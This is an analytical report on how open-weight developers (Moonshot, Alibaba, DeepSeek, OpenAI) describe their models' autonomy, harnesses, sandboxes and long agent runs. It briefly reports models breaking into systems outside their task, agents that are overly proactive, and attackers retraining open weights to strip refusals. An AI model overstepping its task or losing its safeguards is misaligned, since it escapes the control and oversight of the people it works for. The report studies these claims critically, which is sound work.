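# How open-weight developers describe their models' autonomy in release materials

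## What are release materials, and what do "agentic", "autonomous" and "tool" mean in them?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. Somebody with enough hardware can then run the model without going through the developer. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and OpenAI in the United States have released such models since the beginning of 2025. In the accompanying posts and papers, the four companies advertise the models for agentic work, in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software, in some cases for hours without supervision. Advocates of openness who write to governments tend instead to call AI a tool.

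The wording matters to policy because governments are starting to write rules for open models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to require state approval before frontier models go abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology, and a US order restricting DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement. Officials who think of a model as a tool will look first to the person using it. Thinking of it as an agent gives them more reason to ask what the developer trained it to do unsupervised.

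### Open weights and the documents that come with them

Open weights are easy to get. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, for example, has a page on Hugging Face, a website where developers post model files. The page gives one command to install a serving program and another to start the model. However, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so in practice anyone who wants to run it needs a rack of data-centre chips or a hosting company that owns one.

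Developers often call this kind of release "open-source", which overstates how much they release. DeepSeek (2025) called its reasoning model R1 "fully open-source" and put it under the permissive MIT licence, but kept the training data private. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a project that grades AI companies on disclosure, gave the company 0 for explaining how it acquires its data. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the two open-weight models the company released that August, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

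Three kinds of document usually accompany a release, and the same sentence deserves different trust in each.

The launch post is promotional material, published on the company's website on the day of release with benchmark charts and demonstrations. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* post of July 2025, which is typical in tone, says the model "does not just answer; it acts". However, the post ends with a short paragraph on limitations, one of which is that the model may produce incomplete tool calls when a tool's definition is unclear.

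A model card covers a model's use and limits. DeepSeek's card for V3.1 gives a table of parameter counts, download links and the text format for feeding a conversation to the model. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss is mostly about safety testing. OpenAI says it called this a model card instead of its usual "system card" because other people will build the systems around these models and decide how to keep them safe.

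The technical report describes how the developer trained the model, which tests it ran, under what settings, and with what results. It is also the document most likely to be missing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published none for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. If the developer has not published what it measured, a claim of autonomy in its launch post is advertising.

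### One failing test, step by step

Nearly every claim about agents in these documents refers to a language model working with a separate program, called the harness. The model takes in text and puts out text. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that the model cannot edit a file, run a test or remember a previous session on its own. The harness supplies these abilities. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Anthropic's coding product, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

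Suppose a programmer types "the login test fails, fix it". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding, handles a request of this sort, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives a similar bug fix as its example. The run goes roughly like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the programmer's request, a list of available tools, the current folder, and instructions on when to ask for permission.
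2. The model's output is a tool call, a structured request to run the login test.
3. The harness runs the test and adds the result, an error message naming a file and a line, to the end of the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, whose next output is a request to open that file. The harness reads the file and adds its contents.
5. The model outputs a correction, which the harness writes to disk, and then a request to run the test again. This time it passes.
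6. The model outputs an ordinary message ("I fixed the date comparison in the login check") with no tool call in it. The harness takes this as the end of the turn and hands control back to the programmer.

Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states, "The model never runs anything." In each round, the model chooses which file or command to use and whether to continue. The programmer sets the goal and sees the outcome, and the harness handles everything else in between, including any limit on time or the number of rounds. Bolin mentions that one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A long-horizon task, one with many dependent steps, repeats the same loop many more times. The loop can run to the end without a person checking on it.

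Settings largely determine whether a person checks on the agent as it works. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, two of which bear directly on autonomy. The sandbox limits which files, networks and processes the agent's actions can reach. The permission model determines which actions within those limits go ahead automatically, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. One can fail without the other, so an agent in a sound sandbox can still delete the work inside it. The sandbox may also not cover every tool. According to Bolin, Codex applies its sandbox only to its own command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The same model could therefore stop for approval at every command in one installation and run all night without stopping in another.

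The harness also affects how well the model does. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The test had only 50 tasks, so these rates amount to one success and six, and the sixfold ratio is unreliable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Alibaba, provides firmer evidence. The team kept the model (Qwen 3.7-Plus) fixed and added a layer in which one copy of it plans the next subtask, another executes it, and a third inspects the result but cannot change anything. The pass rate rose from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of 114 long computer tasks, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on a test of command-line work.

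Safety results also change with the set-up. Gertler and colleagues report that in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its models' measured tendency to break into systems outside their task was more than a hundred times lower under a production harness and system prompt than in a research set-up. They caution against treating this figure, which is OpenAI's own and comes from a single evaluation, as a general multiplier.

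Developers now train models using particular harnesses, so the boundary between model and harness is less clear than the example suggests. But whoever downloads open weights picks the harness, and may end up with a system that is more capable or less supervised than the one the developer tested. DeepSeek (2026), in its launch post for V4, advertises the model's integration with Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenCode, all harnesses built by others.

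### What the words mean

"Agentic", in release materials, is the developers' word for a model suited to this loop. Strictly, a model alone is not an agent, and Gertler and colleagues reserve the term for the combination of model and harness. Calling the weights agentic is thus a claim about fitness for a role, and it leaves open how much freedom the role involves. (Moonshot, which put "Open Agentic Intelligence" in the title of its K2 post, has a more ambitious definition of its own.)

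"Autonomous" describes the degree to which a system acts without a person choosing or checking its steps. A system can have a lot of autonomy in this sense without setting its own goals, for example by working unattended for a day on an assigned job.

"Tool" is the easiest of the three terms to misread, because it has two unrelated meanings that can appear on the same page. Willison opens *How coding agents work* with the words "as with any tool", meaning the coding agent that a programmer uses. He later defines a tool as "a function that the agent harness makes available to the LLM", such as a weather lookup or a command line. Moonshot uses this second meaning when it writes "Give Kimi K2 your tools and describe your task", where the tools are search engines, calendars and booking sites that the model operates. DeepSeek (2025) also means software that the model calls when it titles a part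 of its V3.2 launch post "Thinking in Tool-Use".

Neither phrase indicates whether the model is itself a tool. A spreadsheet macro calls functions and a human assistant uses a calendar, but people think of only the macro as a tool. So counting how often "tool" appears in a model card would provide no evidence about the tool framing, the description of AI as an instrument whose effects depend on its user.

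### Three questions for any claim of autonomy

Because these adjectives are used so loosely, a reader can compare claims by asking, for each one, who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, and who checks or stops the work and how often.

In the failing-test example, the programmer sets the goal, the model chooses the steps within the harness's permissions, and the programmer checks the work at the end and wherever the harness requires approval. Promotional sentences usually cover only some of these points. Moonshot invites users to "describe your task", which leaves the goal to them, and assures them that "you don't have to write any complex workflow", which leaves the steps to the model. Moonshot says nothing about checking, although in one of the post's examples K2 keeps revising a game until it passes all its tests, so automatic tests determine when the model stops.

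Alibaba makes a stronger claim about supervision for Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026), the company describes the model as operating independently over extended periods without human intervention. The claim is imprecise, since "extended" could mean forty minutes or a weekend. In the example Xinhua reports, people still set the goal, which was to build a software framework.

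DeepSeek's Super-Agent, a harness whose code the company published at the end of October 2026, is a harder case. Constantin (2026), in *DeepSeek Super-Agent takes coding work from GitHub and team chats*, quotes the design's aim, to "take as little human attention as possible". According to a Chinese business news item, 每经网's *DeepSeek发布全新Agent架构* (2026), when a colleague inside the company mentions a software problem in a group chat, the system can pick it up as a possible bug, try to reproduce it and look for a fix, even though nobody has addressed the system. People still make the higher-level decisions and decide whether to accept the finished work.

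The system probably did not set its own goal there in any interesting sense, since DeepSeek's engineers gave it the standing job of dealing with bugs and it found one. But no person assigned that particular task, so this case goes further than the one with the programmer and the login test. The question about goals therefore has to cover both the standing purpose and the individual task, because a developer can let the system choose its tasks while still setting its purpose.

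### The main documents, by date

DeepSeek adopted the vocabulary of agents quickly. It did not mention agents in its R1 post of January 2025. Seven months later it introduced V3.1 as a step into an "agent era", and by September 2026 it was promoting V4.1-Flash partly as a way to cut the cost of running agents (DeepSeek, 2026).

Developers announced two of the models before releasing their weights. Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the week after its launch (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* set a deadline of 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. The table omits Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, because the company kept its weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, as Stan (2026) reported on 16 November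 in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

| Date | Model | Document | How the developer presents the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Launch post, technical report (DeepSeek) | Reasoning on a par with OpenAI's o1 |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Launch post (Moonshot AI) | "Open Agentic Intelligence" |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Model card (OpenAI) | For use "within agentic workflows" |
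| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Launch post (DeepSeek), model card (DeepSeek) | "Our first step toward the agent era" |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Launch post, technical report (DeepSeek) | "Reasoning-first models built for agents" |
| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 Preview | Launch post (DeepSeek) | Affordable long context, "enhanced agentic capabilities" |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Launch announcement (Xinhua) | Largest open-source model by parameter count |
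| 3 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Launch announcement (Xinhua) | Autonomous coding and long-horizon execution |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Launch post (DeepSeek) | Lower memory use and lower agent costs |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Launch post (Moonshot AI), model card (Moonshot AI) | Gains in coding, 3D creation, financial research and "other agentic capabilities" |

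## How does Moonshot describe the autonomy of its Kimi models?

Moonshot AI has released a major Kimi model roughly every three months since July 2025. In its launch posts, it measures how independently the models work by counting tool calls, hours and agents, and these counts have grown quickly. In almost every example, though, a person chose the task.

### The Kimi K2 launch post

Two sentences in the K2 post set the tone for Moonshot AI's later posts. The slogan "does not just answer; it acts" distinguishes K2 from a chatbot, whose advice a person has to carry out. Moonshot also writes that, on the command line, K2 "understands your environment, decides what actions to take, and executes them seamlessly". "Decides" is stronger than "acts" because it implies that the model has a choice. But K2 chooses only its actions, in an environment that belongs to the user, who presumably has a task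 in mind.

Moonshot reports how many actions K2 takes in its demonstrations, including small steps such as scrolls that nobody had to specify. K2 analyses salaries for remote work in 16 calls to IPython, a program that runs Python code piece by piece, and turns the results into statistics, charts and an interactive web page. It builds a website called "Stanford NLP Genealogy" with 5 searches, 4 page visits, 3 clicks, 5 scrolls, 6 edits and 2 deployments. It plans a trip to see Coldplay in London in 17 tool calls covering search, a calendar, Gmail, flights, Airbnb and restaurant bookings.

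In the concert example, the person sets the goal of seeing Coldplay in London, and the model chooses the steps, such as whether to check the calendar before looking at flights. The model has real discretion here, because a clash of dates changes what should happen next, and a programmer who scripted the trip would have had to foresee it.

Who checks the work is less clear. Moonshot writes that K2 "crafted the plan for you", which suggests an itinerary that the fan reads before paying for anything, but a model with access to Gmail and restaurant bookings could also send messages and reserve tables. Moonshot does not state whether K2 did so, or whether the harness required approval first. The count of seventeen calls therefore does not show how much autonomy K2 had, since producing an itinerary involves much less autonomy than booking a non-refundable flight.

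Moonshot makes more modest claims further down the page. Its web and phone apps did not yet support MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside software), so someone using the free Kimi app that day probably could not have repeated the concert example. Moonshot also reports that K2 does worse at building complete software projects from a single prompt than inside an agentic framework. It calls K2 a foundation for a general agent, which would also need extended reasoning and vision.

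### Moonshot's definition of agentic intelligence

Moonshot's technical report for K2, first published in July 2025 and revised in February 2026, defines agentic intelligence as the capability of models to "autonomously perceive, plan, reason, and act within complex and dynamic environments". The definition does not mention choosing goals. It also does not mention supervision or explain "autonomously", so a model that stopped for permission before every action could arguably meet it as well as one that never stopped.

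The definition also places agency in the model alone and leaves out the harness. Moonshot has been blunter about this elsewhere. *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, quotes the company (in machine translation) as having trained K2 "into a native Agent" that can use more than 20 tools, including a browser, a terminal and an image generator. The word "native" is partly justified, because training can build the habit of using tools into the weights so that nobody has to script it, but the harness still supplies the tools.

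The report's introduction then makes a more ambitious claim, that an agent can use this approach to acquire "superhuman capabilities through its own exploration and exploitation". Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown, and exploitation means repeating those that have worked. Moonshot introduces the claim with "It is believed" and doesn't say who believes it, but the launch post cites David Silver and Richard Sutton, two researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), who proclaimed an "Era of Experience" in 2025. The argument is that a model trained to imitate human writing is limited to what people have written down, while a model rewarded for successful actions can find methods that nobody has recorded.

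This needs a reliable signal of success. The rules of Go determine who won, but there is no such test for whether a research report is good. For K2, Moonshot addressed this problem partly by having the model grade its own work.

Even if the argument is right, the exploration happens in training. Moonshot supplied practice tasks and rubrics for judging success, and K2 explored ways to meet them. A downloaded copy of K2 keeps the same weights from job to job unless somebody retrains it. Moonshot's phrase "actively learn through interactions" therefore describes how it makes its models. A user who takes the phrase as a description of the product will expect an agent that improves with practice.

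Moonshot also lists "real-world autonomy", along with tool use and software development, as an area that agentic intelligence will affect. It does not explain the phrase there, but it seems to mean more than programming, since the simulated tools it built for K2's training include categories such as financial trading and robot control.

During training, K2 acts as a critic, ranking pairs of answers against rubrics that express Moonshot's values for its assistant. Moonshot writes that in this role K2 "retains the flexibility to weigh [the rubrics] against its internal priors". Out of context, this passage could also mislead readers into thinking that K2 has discretion over its own rules.

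### From tool calls to hours and agents

The table gives the largest figures in Moonshot's launch posts from K2 to K3.

| Date | Model | Tool calls or steps in one task | Length of run | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | 25 | None given | 1 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 200 to 300 | None given | 1, or 8 parallel attempts in "Heavy Mode" |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 1,500 | None given | 100 |
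| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 4,000 | 13 hours for coding, 5 days for operations | 300 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | About 3,900 searches and data pulls | 48 hours | More than 20 |

Moonshot described the autonomy of its Kimi models by the number of tool calls in 2025, then added the number of agents in January 2026 and hours in April. These units measure different things, and a larger number in one of them does not necessarily mean that the model works longer without help.

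Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* claims that the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in succession "without human interference". Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, quotes the same range from the model card, where Moonshot also claims that tool use stays stable throughout. The example in Moonshot's post is much shorter. It is a doctoral-level mathematics problem that took 23 rounds of reasoning and tool calls.

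The figure of 300 also matches the step limit that Moonshot's harness imposed in the web-search tests. The limit on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was 120. The upper end of the claim may therefore reflect the harness's limit, and the model might have been able to continue past it.

NVIDIA's model card *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) gives a more informative version of the claim, saying that the model maintains "coherent goal-directed behavior" over 200 to 300 calls, where earlier models degraded after 30 to 50. This is a claim about reliability over long sequences, in which errors accumulate quickly. A model that made an unrecoverable mistake in 1% of its steps would finish about three in four 30-step jobs, but only about one in twenty 300-step jobs. "Goal-directed" here means that the model holds on to a goal given in the prompt.

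Less than three months later, Moonshot was describing long sequences of steps as a problem. The technical report for its next model, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), says that K2 Thinking and similar systems suffer "unacceptable latency" because each step has to wait for the one before. A long job also fills the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* explains that the system then has to summarise earlier work, loses detail and reasons less well afterwards.

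Moonshot AI writes in *Kimi K2.5* that the model can "self-direct" a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents, with no roles or workflow defined beforehand. Willison, in a piece also titled *Kimi K2.5*, takes this to mean that the model is better at long series of tool calls and that Moonshot has trained it to break up tasks for several agents.

The technical report supports Willison's reading. Moonshot trained an orchestrator, a model that can create sub-agents and give them tasks. It kept the sub-agents' weights frozen, so that only the orchestrator learned. Had both been learning, a wrong answer would not have shown whether the orchestrator had delegated badly or a sub-agent had done its part badly. The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

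r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the score for the finished task. The term r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. That reward alone would encourage the model to create sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards the share of subtasks they complete. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf by the end.

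The team also limited the number of "critical steps" in each run. This measure adds the orchestrator's steps in each stage to those of the slowest sub-agent, so delegation helps only when it saves time. If the orchestrator spends one step creating three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the agents took 53 in total. Splitting the 30-step job in half between two sub-agents would reduce the count to 16.

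The training prompts set tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its budget. They did not tell the model to delegate, and it learned when splitting a task helped. The Kimi Team reports that on broad web searches the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and that its accuracy score rose from 72.8% to 79.0%.

"Self-directed" therefore means that nobody tells K2.5 how to divide a task. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm Capabilities* goes further, describing the swarm as an organisation with a boss and employees that is "not designed by humans; it is designed by AI itself". That fairly describes how the swarm divides a particular job, but Moonshot's engineers designed the arrangement of one orchestrator over many sub-agents and rewarded the model for using it. In one of the company's web-search tests, they also capped the orchestrator at 15 steps and each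 sub-agent at 100.

With K2.6, Moonshot raised the maximum to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, and titled a product page for the model "From Code to Creation, From One to Many". That averages about 13 steps per sub-agent. K2.5's maximums of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 calls average 15 calls each, and K2 made 17 calls to plan the concert trip. (A real job may not reach both of a model's maximums together.) A larger swarm does more work overall, but the average sub-agent does not work alone for any longer than K2 did in July 2025.

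The examples fit this pattern. In one, K2.6 takes a job-seeker's CV, creates 100 sub-agents to find 100 suitable openings in California, and writes a tailored résumé for each. In another, 300 sub-agents look for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. People do supervise such work less closely, since hardly anyone will read 100 résumés with care, but that is because there is so much of it, and each piece is short.

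Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* describes two long runs by a single agent. In one, K2.6 set up a small language model on a Mac and rewrote the program that runs it in Zig, a little-used programming language. Over 12 hours and more than 4,000 tool calls, K2.6 raised the small model's speed from about 15 to about 193 tokens (fragments of words) per second. In the other, K2.6 "autonomously overhauled" exchange-core, an eight-year-old open-source program that matches buy and sell orders on a financial exchange. Over 13 hours, it tried 12 strategies, made over 1,000 tool calls and changed more than 4,000 lines of code. Throughput rose from 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions per second on one measure, and from 1.23 to 2.86 million on another.

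The two runs took about the same time, but one involved four times as many calls. The hours include time spent compiling code or running benchmarks, so they are a poor measure of how many decisions the model made and a better measure of how long a person could leave the model unattended.

Both tasks also had an automatic score. After each attempt, K2.6 could measure the speed and keep or discard the change without human input. This scoring makes a 13-hour run practical, but it also limits how far the result applies to tasks with no comparable score, such as drafting a contract.

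Moonshot gives K2.6 a good deal of personality here, calling it "an expert systems architect" and saying it "boldly reconfigured" the exchange program. The model cut the number of threads (parallel lines of execution) assigned to two of the program's components from six to three. That may well have been a clever change, but readers can't tell from the word "boldly" whether anyone reviewed it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which SemiAnalysis dates to 16 July, reports that K3 designed, optimised and verified a chip in one autonomous 48-hour run, using open-source design software. This is the longest single run in the launch posts for which Moonshot describes one finished product. The chip is meant to run a very small model built on K3's own architecture. In simulation, it fits within 4 square millimetres, runs at 100 MHz and produces over 8,700 tokens per second. Moonshot calls the project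 an early proof of concept, and these figures are for a design, not a manufactured chip. The company does not say how many such runs it tried, so the example shows that K3 can do this but not how often.

The K3 post also measures autonomy by how long a person would have needed to do the same work. Moonshot says K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours, while an experienced researcher would typically need one to two weeks. The model read more than 20 papers, tested over 300 equations of state (descriptions of how matter behaves under pressure) and found inconsistencies in published formulas. This is probably the most useful of Moonshot's measures for a buyer. It is also the easiest to inflate, because it depends on the company's own estimate of how fast a person would work.

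In the K3 post, Moonshot describes an interactive website about the history of AI chips as the product of "120+ rounds of recursive self-improvement", a phrase that could badly mislead. In writing about AI risk, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system makes itself more capable and then uses the new capability to improve itself further, whereas K3 was revising a website. Moonshot also reports that, late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. This is closer to the usual meaning because an AI model did part of the work of building its successor, but Moonshot gives it much less emphasis.

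Moonshot describes the autonomy of K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by counting "missions". The model built a simulator of human walking on top of an open-source anatomical model with 402 muscle components. Moonshot reports that over 167 missions and 420 independent reviews, K3.1 Pro got the simulated body from collapsing within seconds to walking for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward failed to improve the arm movement, it stopped adjusting the reward and ran experiments on the simulator's physics instead. Changing methods like this is a more interesting kind of independence than a long run. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) likewise finds the largest gains in work that involves repeated coding, debugging and revision. How autonomous the model was in the walking project depends on who did the reviews. It was closely supervised if people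 did them, but may have had almost no supervision if other copies of the model did.

### Who states the task

From K2 to K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's examples mostly start with a person's request. Moonshot says its demonstrations of K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6 came from "a single prompt". With that phrase, it advertises how little a person has to do, but also acknowledges that a person has to write the prompt. The user instructions in Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* begin "Describe your task and send it" and give the example of collecting more than 200 articles by the investor Paul Graham. The user can then watch the sub-agents work.

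Some of the initiative also came from instructions. In the tests of K2.5, Moonshot used system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's request, to tell the model to use tools deeply and proactively. It used the same prompts for K2.6.

The main departures from this pattern are in the K2.6 post. Under the heading "Proactive Agents", Moonshot AI describes agents that run around the clock in the background, manage schedules and work across several applications. Its engineers used one for five days to monitor systems and respond to incidents, "from alert to resolution". An alarm started each piece of work without a person having to ask, but the engineers had still given the agent its standing job, much as DeepSeek's engineers did with Super-Agent.

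This example is more significant than the concert trip because the engineers belong to the team that runs Moonshot's infrastructure for reinforcement learning, so the agent was apparently looking after systems on which the company trains its models. Moonshot does not say in the text whether anyone had to approve the agent's repairs. It presents this way of working as a general feature of the model, listing "proactive autonomous execution" among the model's practical capabilities in the model card on Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page.

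In another example, K2.6 found 30 shops in Los Angeles that had no website and made a landing page for each. Moonshot describes this as "opportunity discovery", but a person had most likely asked the model to look for such shops, although Moonshot does not print the prompt.

Moonshot uses its boldest wording for Claw Groups, a research preview in which people and agents share a workspace and K2.6 coordinates. The company announces that it is "moving beyond simply asking AI a question or assigning AI a task" and that humans and AI will be "genuine partners". Taken literally, this means a person no longer states the task, but the product description is less radical. K2.6 matches tasks to agents according to their skills and tools, reassigns work when an agent stalls, and manages each deliverable "from initiation through validation to completion". Moonshot does not claim that K2.6 decides the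 group's purpose, or say who decides when humans and AI disagree. By July, the company was warning that K3 could be too proactive when a user's intent was unclear.

Moonshot uses Claw Groups for its own marketing. The company writes that it runs launch campaigns with a team of K2.6 agents, including "Demo Makers", "Benchmark Makers" and "Social Media Agents", and it thanks them in the post. K2.6 may therefore have helped produce some of the material that advertises its autonomy, though Moonshot does not identify which parts.

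## How do Alibaba and DeepSeek describe the autonomy of their models?

Alibaba and DeepSeek started advertising open models for agentic work within a month of each other, in July and August 2025, but their language has since diverged. In its marketing, Alibaba usually treats the model itself as the agent, and by August 2026 it was claiming that its flagship could work for days without people. DeepSeek usually uses "agent" to mean the software around the model, and it doesn't mention in its launch posts how long a model can work alone.

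### Qwen3-Coder and Qwen Code

Qwen, Alibaba's model team, introduced Qwen3-Coder on 22 July 2025 as "our most agentic code model to date". The team claimed the best results among open models in agentic coding, agentic browser use and agentic tool use, and described the model as comparable to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In agentic coding, a model works through a code repository, much as in the failing-test example. In browser use it operates websites, and in tool use it calls functions a developer has provided.

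Qwen calls this model its "most agentic" but does not explain what makes it more agentic than the others. The post gives no tool-call counts or run lengths, although Moonshot was already counting calls for K2 that month. Qwen comes closest to an explanation in a passage on training, where it writes that real software engineering involves "planning, using tools, receiving feedback, and making decisions" over many turns. These are decisions about how to do an assigned job. Qwen also describes delegated work when it hopes that its coding agent will take on "more complex and tedious tasks".

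The team released the model with Qwen Code, a command-line harness adapted from a Google program that the post calls "Gemini Code". (Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-Coder*, points out that the real name is Gemini CLI.) Qwen changed the prompts and the format of tool calls to suit its own model. It also explained how to run Qwen3-Coder, which Alibaba calls its "most agentic" model, inside Claude Code, a competitor's agent. This takes two settings. One replaces the address of Anthropic's servers with Alibaba's, and the other supplies an Alibaba key.

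Alibaba Cloud, the division that sells access to the models, was bolder in its announcement. It wrote that Qwen Code lets developers "delegate engineering tasks to AI" and that agentic coding makes programming "more autonomous". Delegating a task normally means leaving the other party to work out how to do it. However, Alibaba Cloud also described Qwen3-Coder as "a valuable tool for global developers". Here, unlike in most release materials, "tool" refers to the model. It is probably a stock phrase, and Alibaba Cloud draws no conclusion from it about who answers for the model's actions. Still, Alibaba Cloud apparently saw no conflict between calling the model a tool and inviting developers to delegate work to it.

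The model card on Hugging Face repeats the "most agentic" sentence, but further down Qwen gives the model's type as "Causal Language Models". "Causal" here means that the model predicts each fragment of text only from the text before it, not that it causes things to happen.

Under the heading "Agentic Coding", Qwen demonstrates tool calling with a function that squares a number. The user asks for the square of 1024, and the model should respond with a request to run the function. The sample code prints the response and ends there, without running anything. (A harness that did run the function would probably get an error, because the tool's description names the input "input_num" and the function expects "num".)

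The post and the card are compatible, since the post describes what the model can do inside a harness and the card describes the files. But the card's example covers only the second of the six steps in the failing-test run. The model has one tool and nothing to plan, so the example shows that it can format a request but gives no evidence of autonomy.

### Qwen from early 2026

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen Team's next technical paper on coding, is worded more carefully. It calls the new, smaller model a language model "specialized for coding agents". These agents are programs such as OpenHands, Claude Code and Qwen Code, which the team also calls frameworks or scaffolds.

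The team had an experimental reason to distinguish the model from the framework. When it trained models on records of work done in one framework and tested them in another, the skills did not transfer well. Training on OpenHands records helped little in SWE-agent, another framework, although training on SWE-agent records worked moderately well in OpenHands. A model's agentic ability thus seems to depend partly on practice with a particular framework.

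The team also describes training Qwen3-Coder-Next towards "proactive engagement", which includes anticipating what the user will need next. They used a separate model to rank candidate answers partly on style, then trained Qwen3-Coder-Next on the rankings. So some of the initiative users notice in a Qwen model is a style of answering that Alibaba chose, which doesn't show that the model pursues goals of its own.

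Alibaba again called its model an agent when it released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Alibaba (2026) announced that the model can "act as a visual agent" that interacts with smartphones and computers. The company puts quotation marks around "see" when describing how agents interpret what is on the screen, but not around "take actions". It also notes in the announcement that the model outputs only text. A harness has to turn that text into taps and clicks.

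The longer launch post, Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, is subtitled "Towards Native Multimodal Agents", which accurately presents such agents as a goal. The Qwen Team describes the model as a foundation for "universal digital agents" and calls existing systems "today's task-bound assistants". It wants to build systems that "function autonomously over time" and carry out "complex, multi-day objectives". These would need memory that lasts between sessions, interfaces to the physical world, ways to improve themselves, and "economic awareness", which seems to mean staying within a budget.

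This is the clearest statement in Alibaba's release materials of what its models could not yet do. The "persistent" partner the team has in mind would carry on after finishing a task, whereas a task-bound assistant stops. An objective also leaves more for the agent to work out than a task does. For example, an agent given the objective "keep the login system working", rather than the task "fix the login test", has to notice for itself that a test is failing. The team does not say who would set the objectives.

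Three months later, Alibaba advertised a long run by Qwen3.7-Max, a model whose weights it kept closed. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* (2026), the model ran for about 35 hours on hardware that was new to it and made 1,158 tool calls. VentureBeat quotes Qwen as calling this "continuous autonomous execution".

*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* also reports that the job was an internal test in which the model had to speed up an attention kernel, the low-level program for one of the main calculations in a language model. Qwen3.7-Max ran 432 tests of candidate code and ended with a version roughly ten times faster than a standard one. As in Moonshot's long runs with K2.6, the model could tell from the measured speed whether each change had helped, so nobody had to judge the intermediate results.

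### Qwen3.8-Max and the 16-day project

Alibaba made its strongest claim about autonomy on 3 August 2026, with Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba (2026) says the model operates "without human intervention" for "extended periods", and reports that it "autonomously executed" a software project over 16 days in internal testing. That is more than three times the longest period in Moonshot's launch posts up to K3. In its report on the launch, The Decoder, an AI news site, describes the model as able to handle complex work by itself for days.

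The figure is hard to interpret because the model may have worked for all of the "16-day period" or for only an hour a day. Qwen3.7-Max's 35 hours were continuous, so they may be more impressive.

People may also have been more involved than "without human intervention" suggests. Alibaba uses that phrase for the model's abilities in general, in the sentence before it introduces the project. In the project itself, the model drew on the programming community's best practices, its own test results and user feedback, so somebody was probably trying the software and commenting on it. Alibaba does not say whether these comments were bug reports or instructions. If users only reported bugs, they had about as much control as customers have over a company's programmers, but if they gave instructions, the project was closer to a long collaboration.

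Those 16 days produced oh-my-cli, which Alibaba calls a "self-evolving agent framework". In July 2025, Qwen wrote that it was exploring whether its coding agent could "achieve self-improvement", and in February 2026 it listed "self-directed improvement mechanisms" as future work. By August, Alibaba was describing a finished product as self-evolving, but the term now referred to the framework, a program that surrounds a model. Experiments by Ma and colleagues showed that better harness code can make an agent considerably more capable, but such code does not change the model's weights.

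Alibaba says Qwen3.8-Max has "closed-loop adaptive learning capabilities." The company does not mention any change to the weights during use, so "learning" most likely means that the model adjusts its approach in response to feedback within one job.

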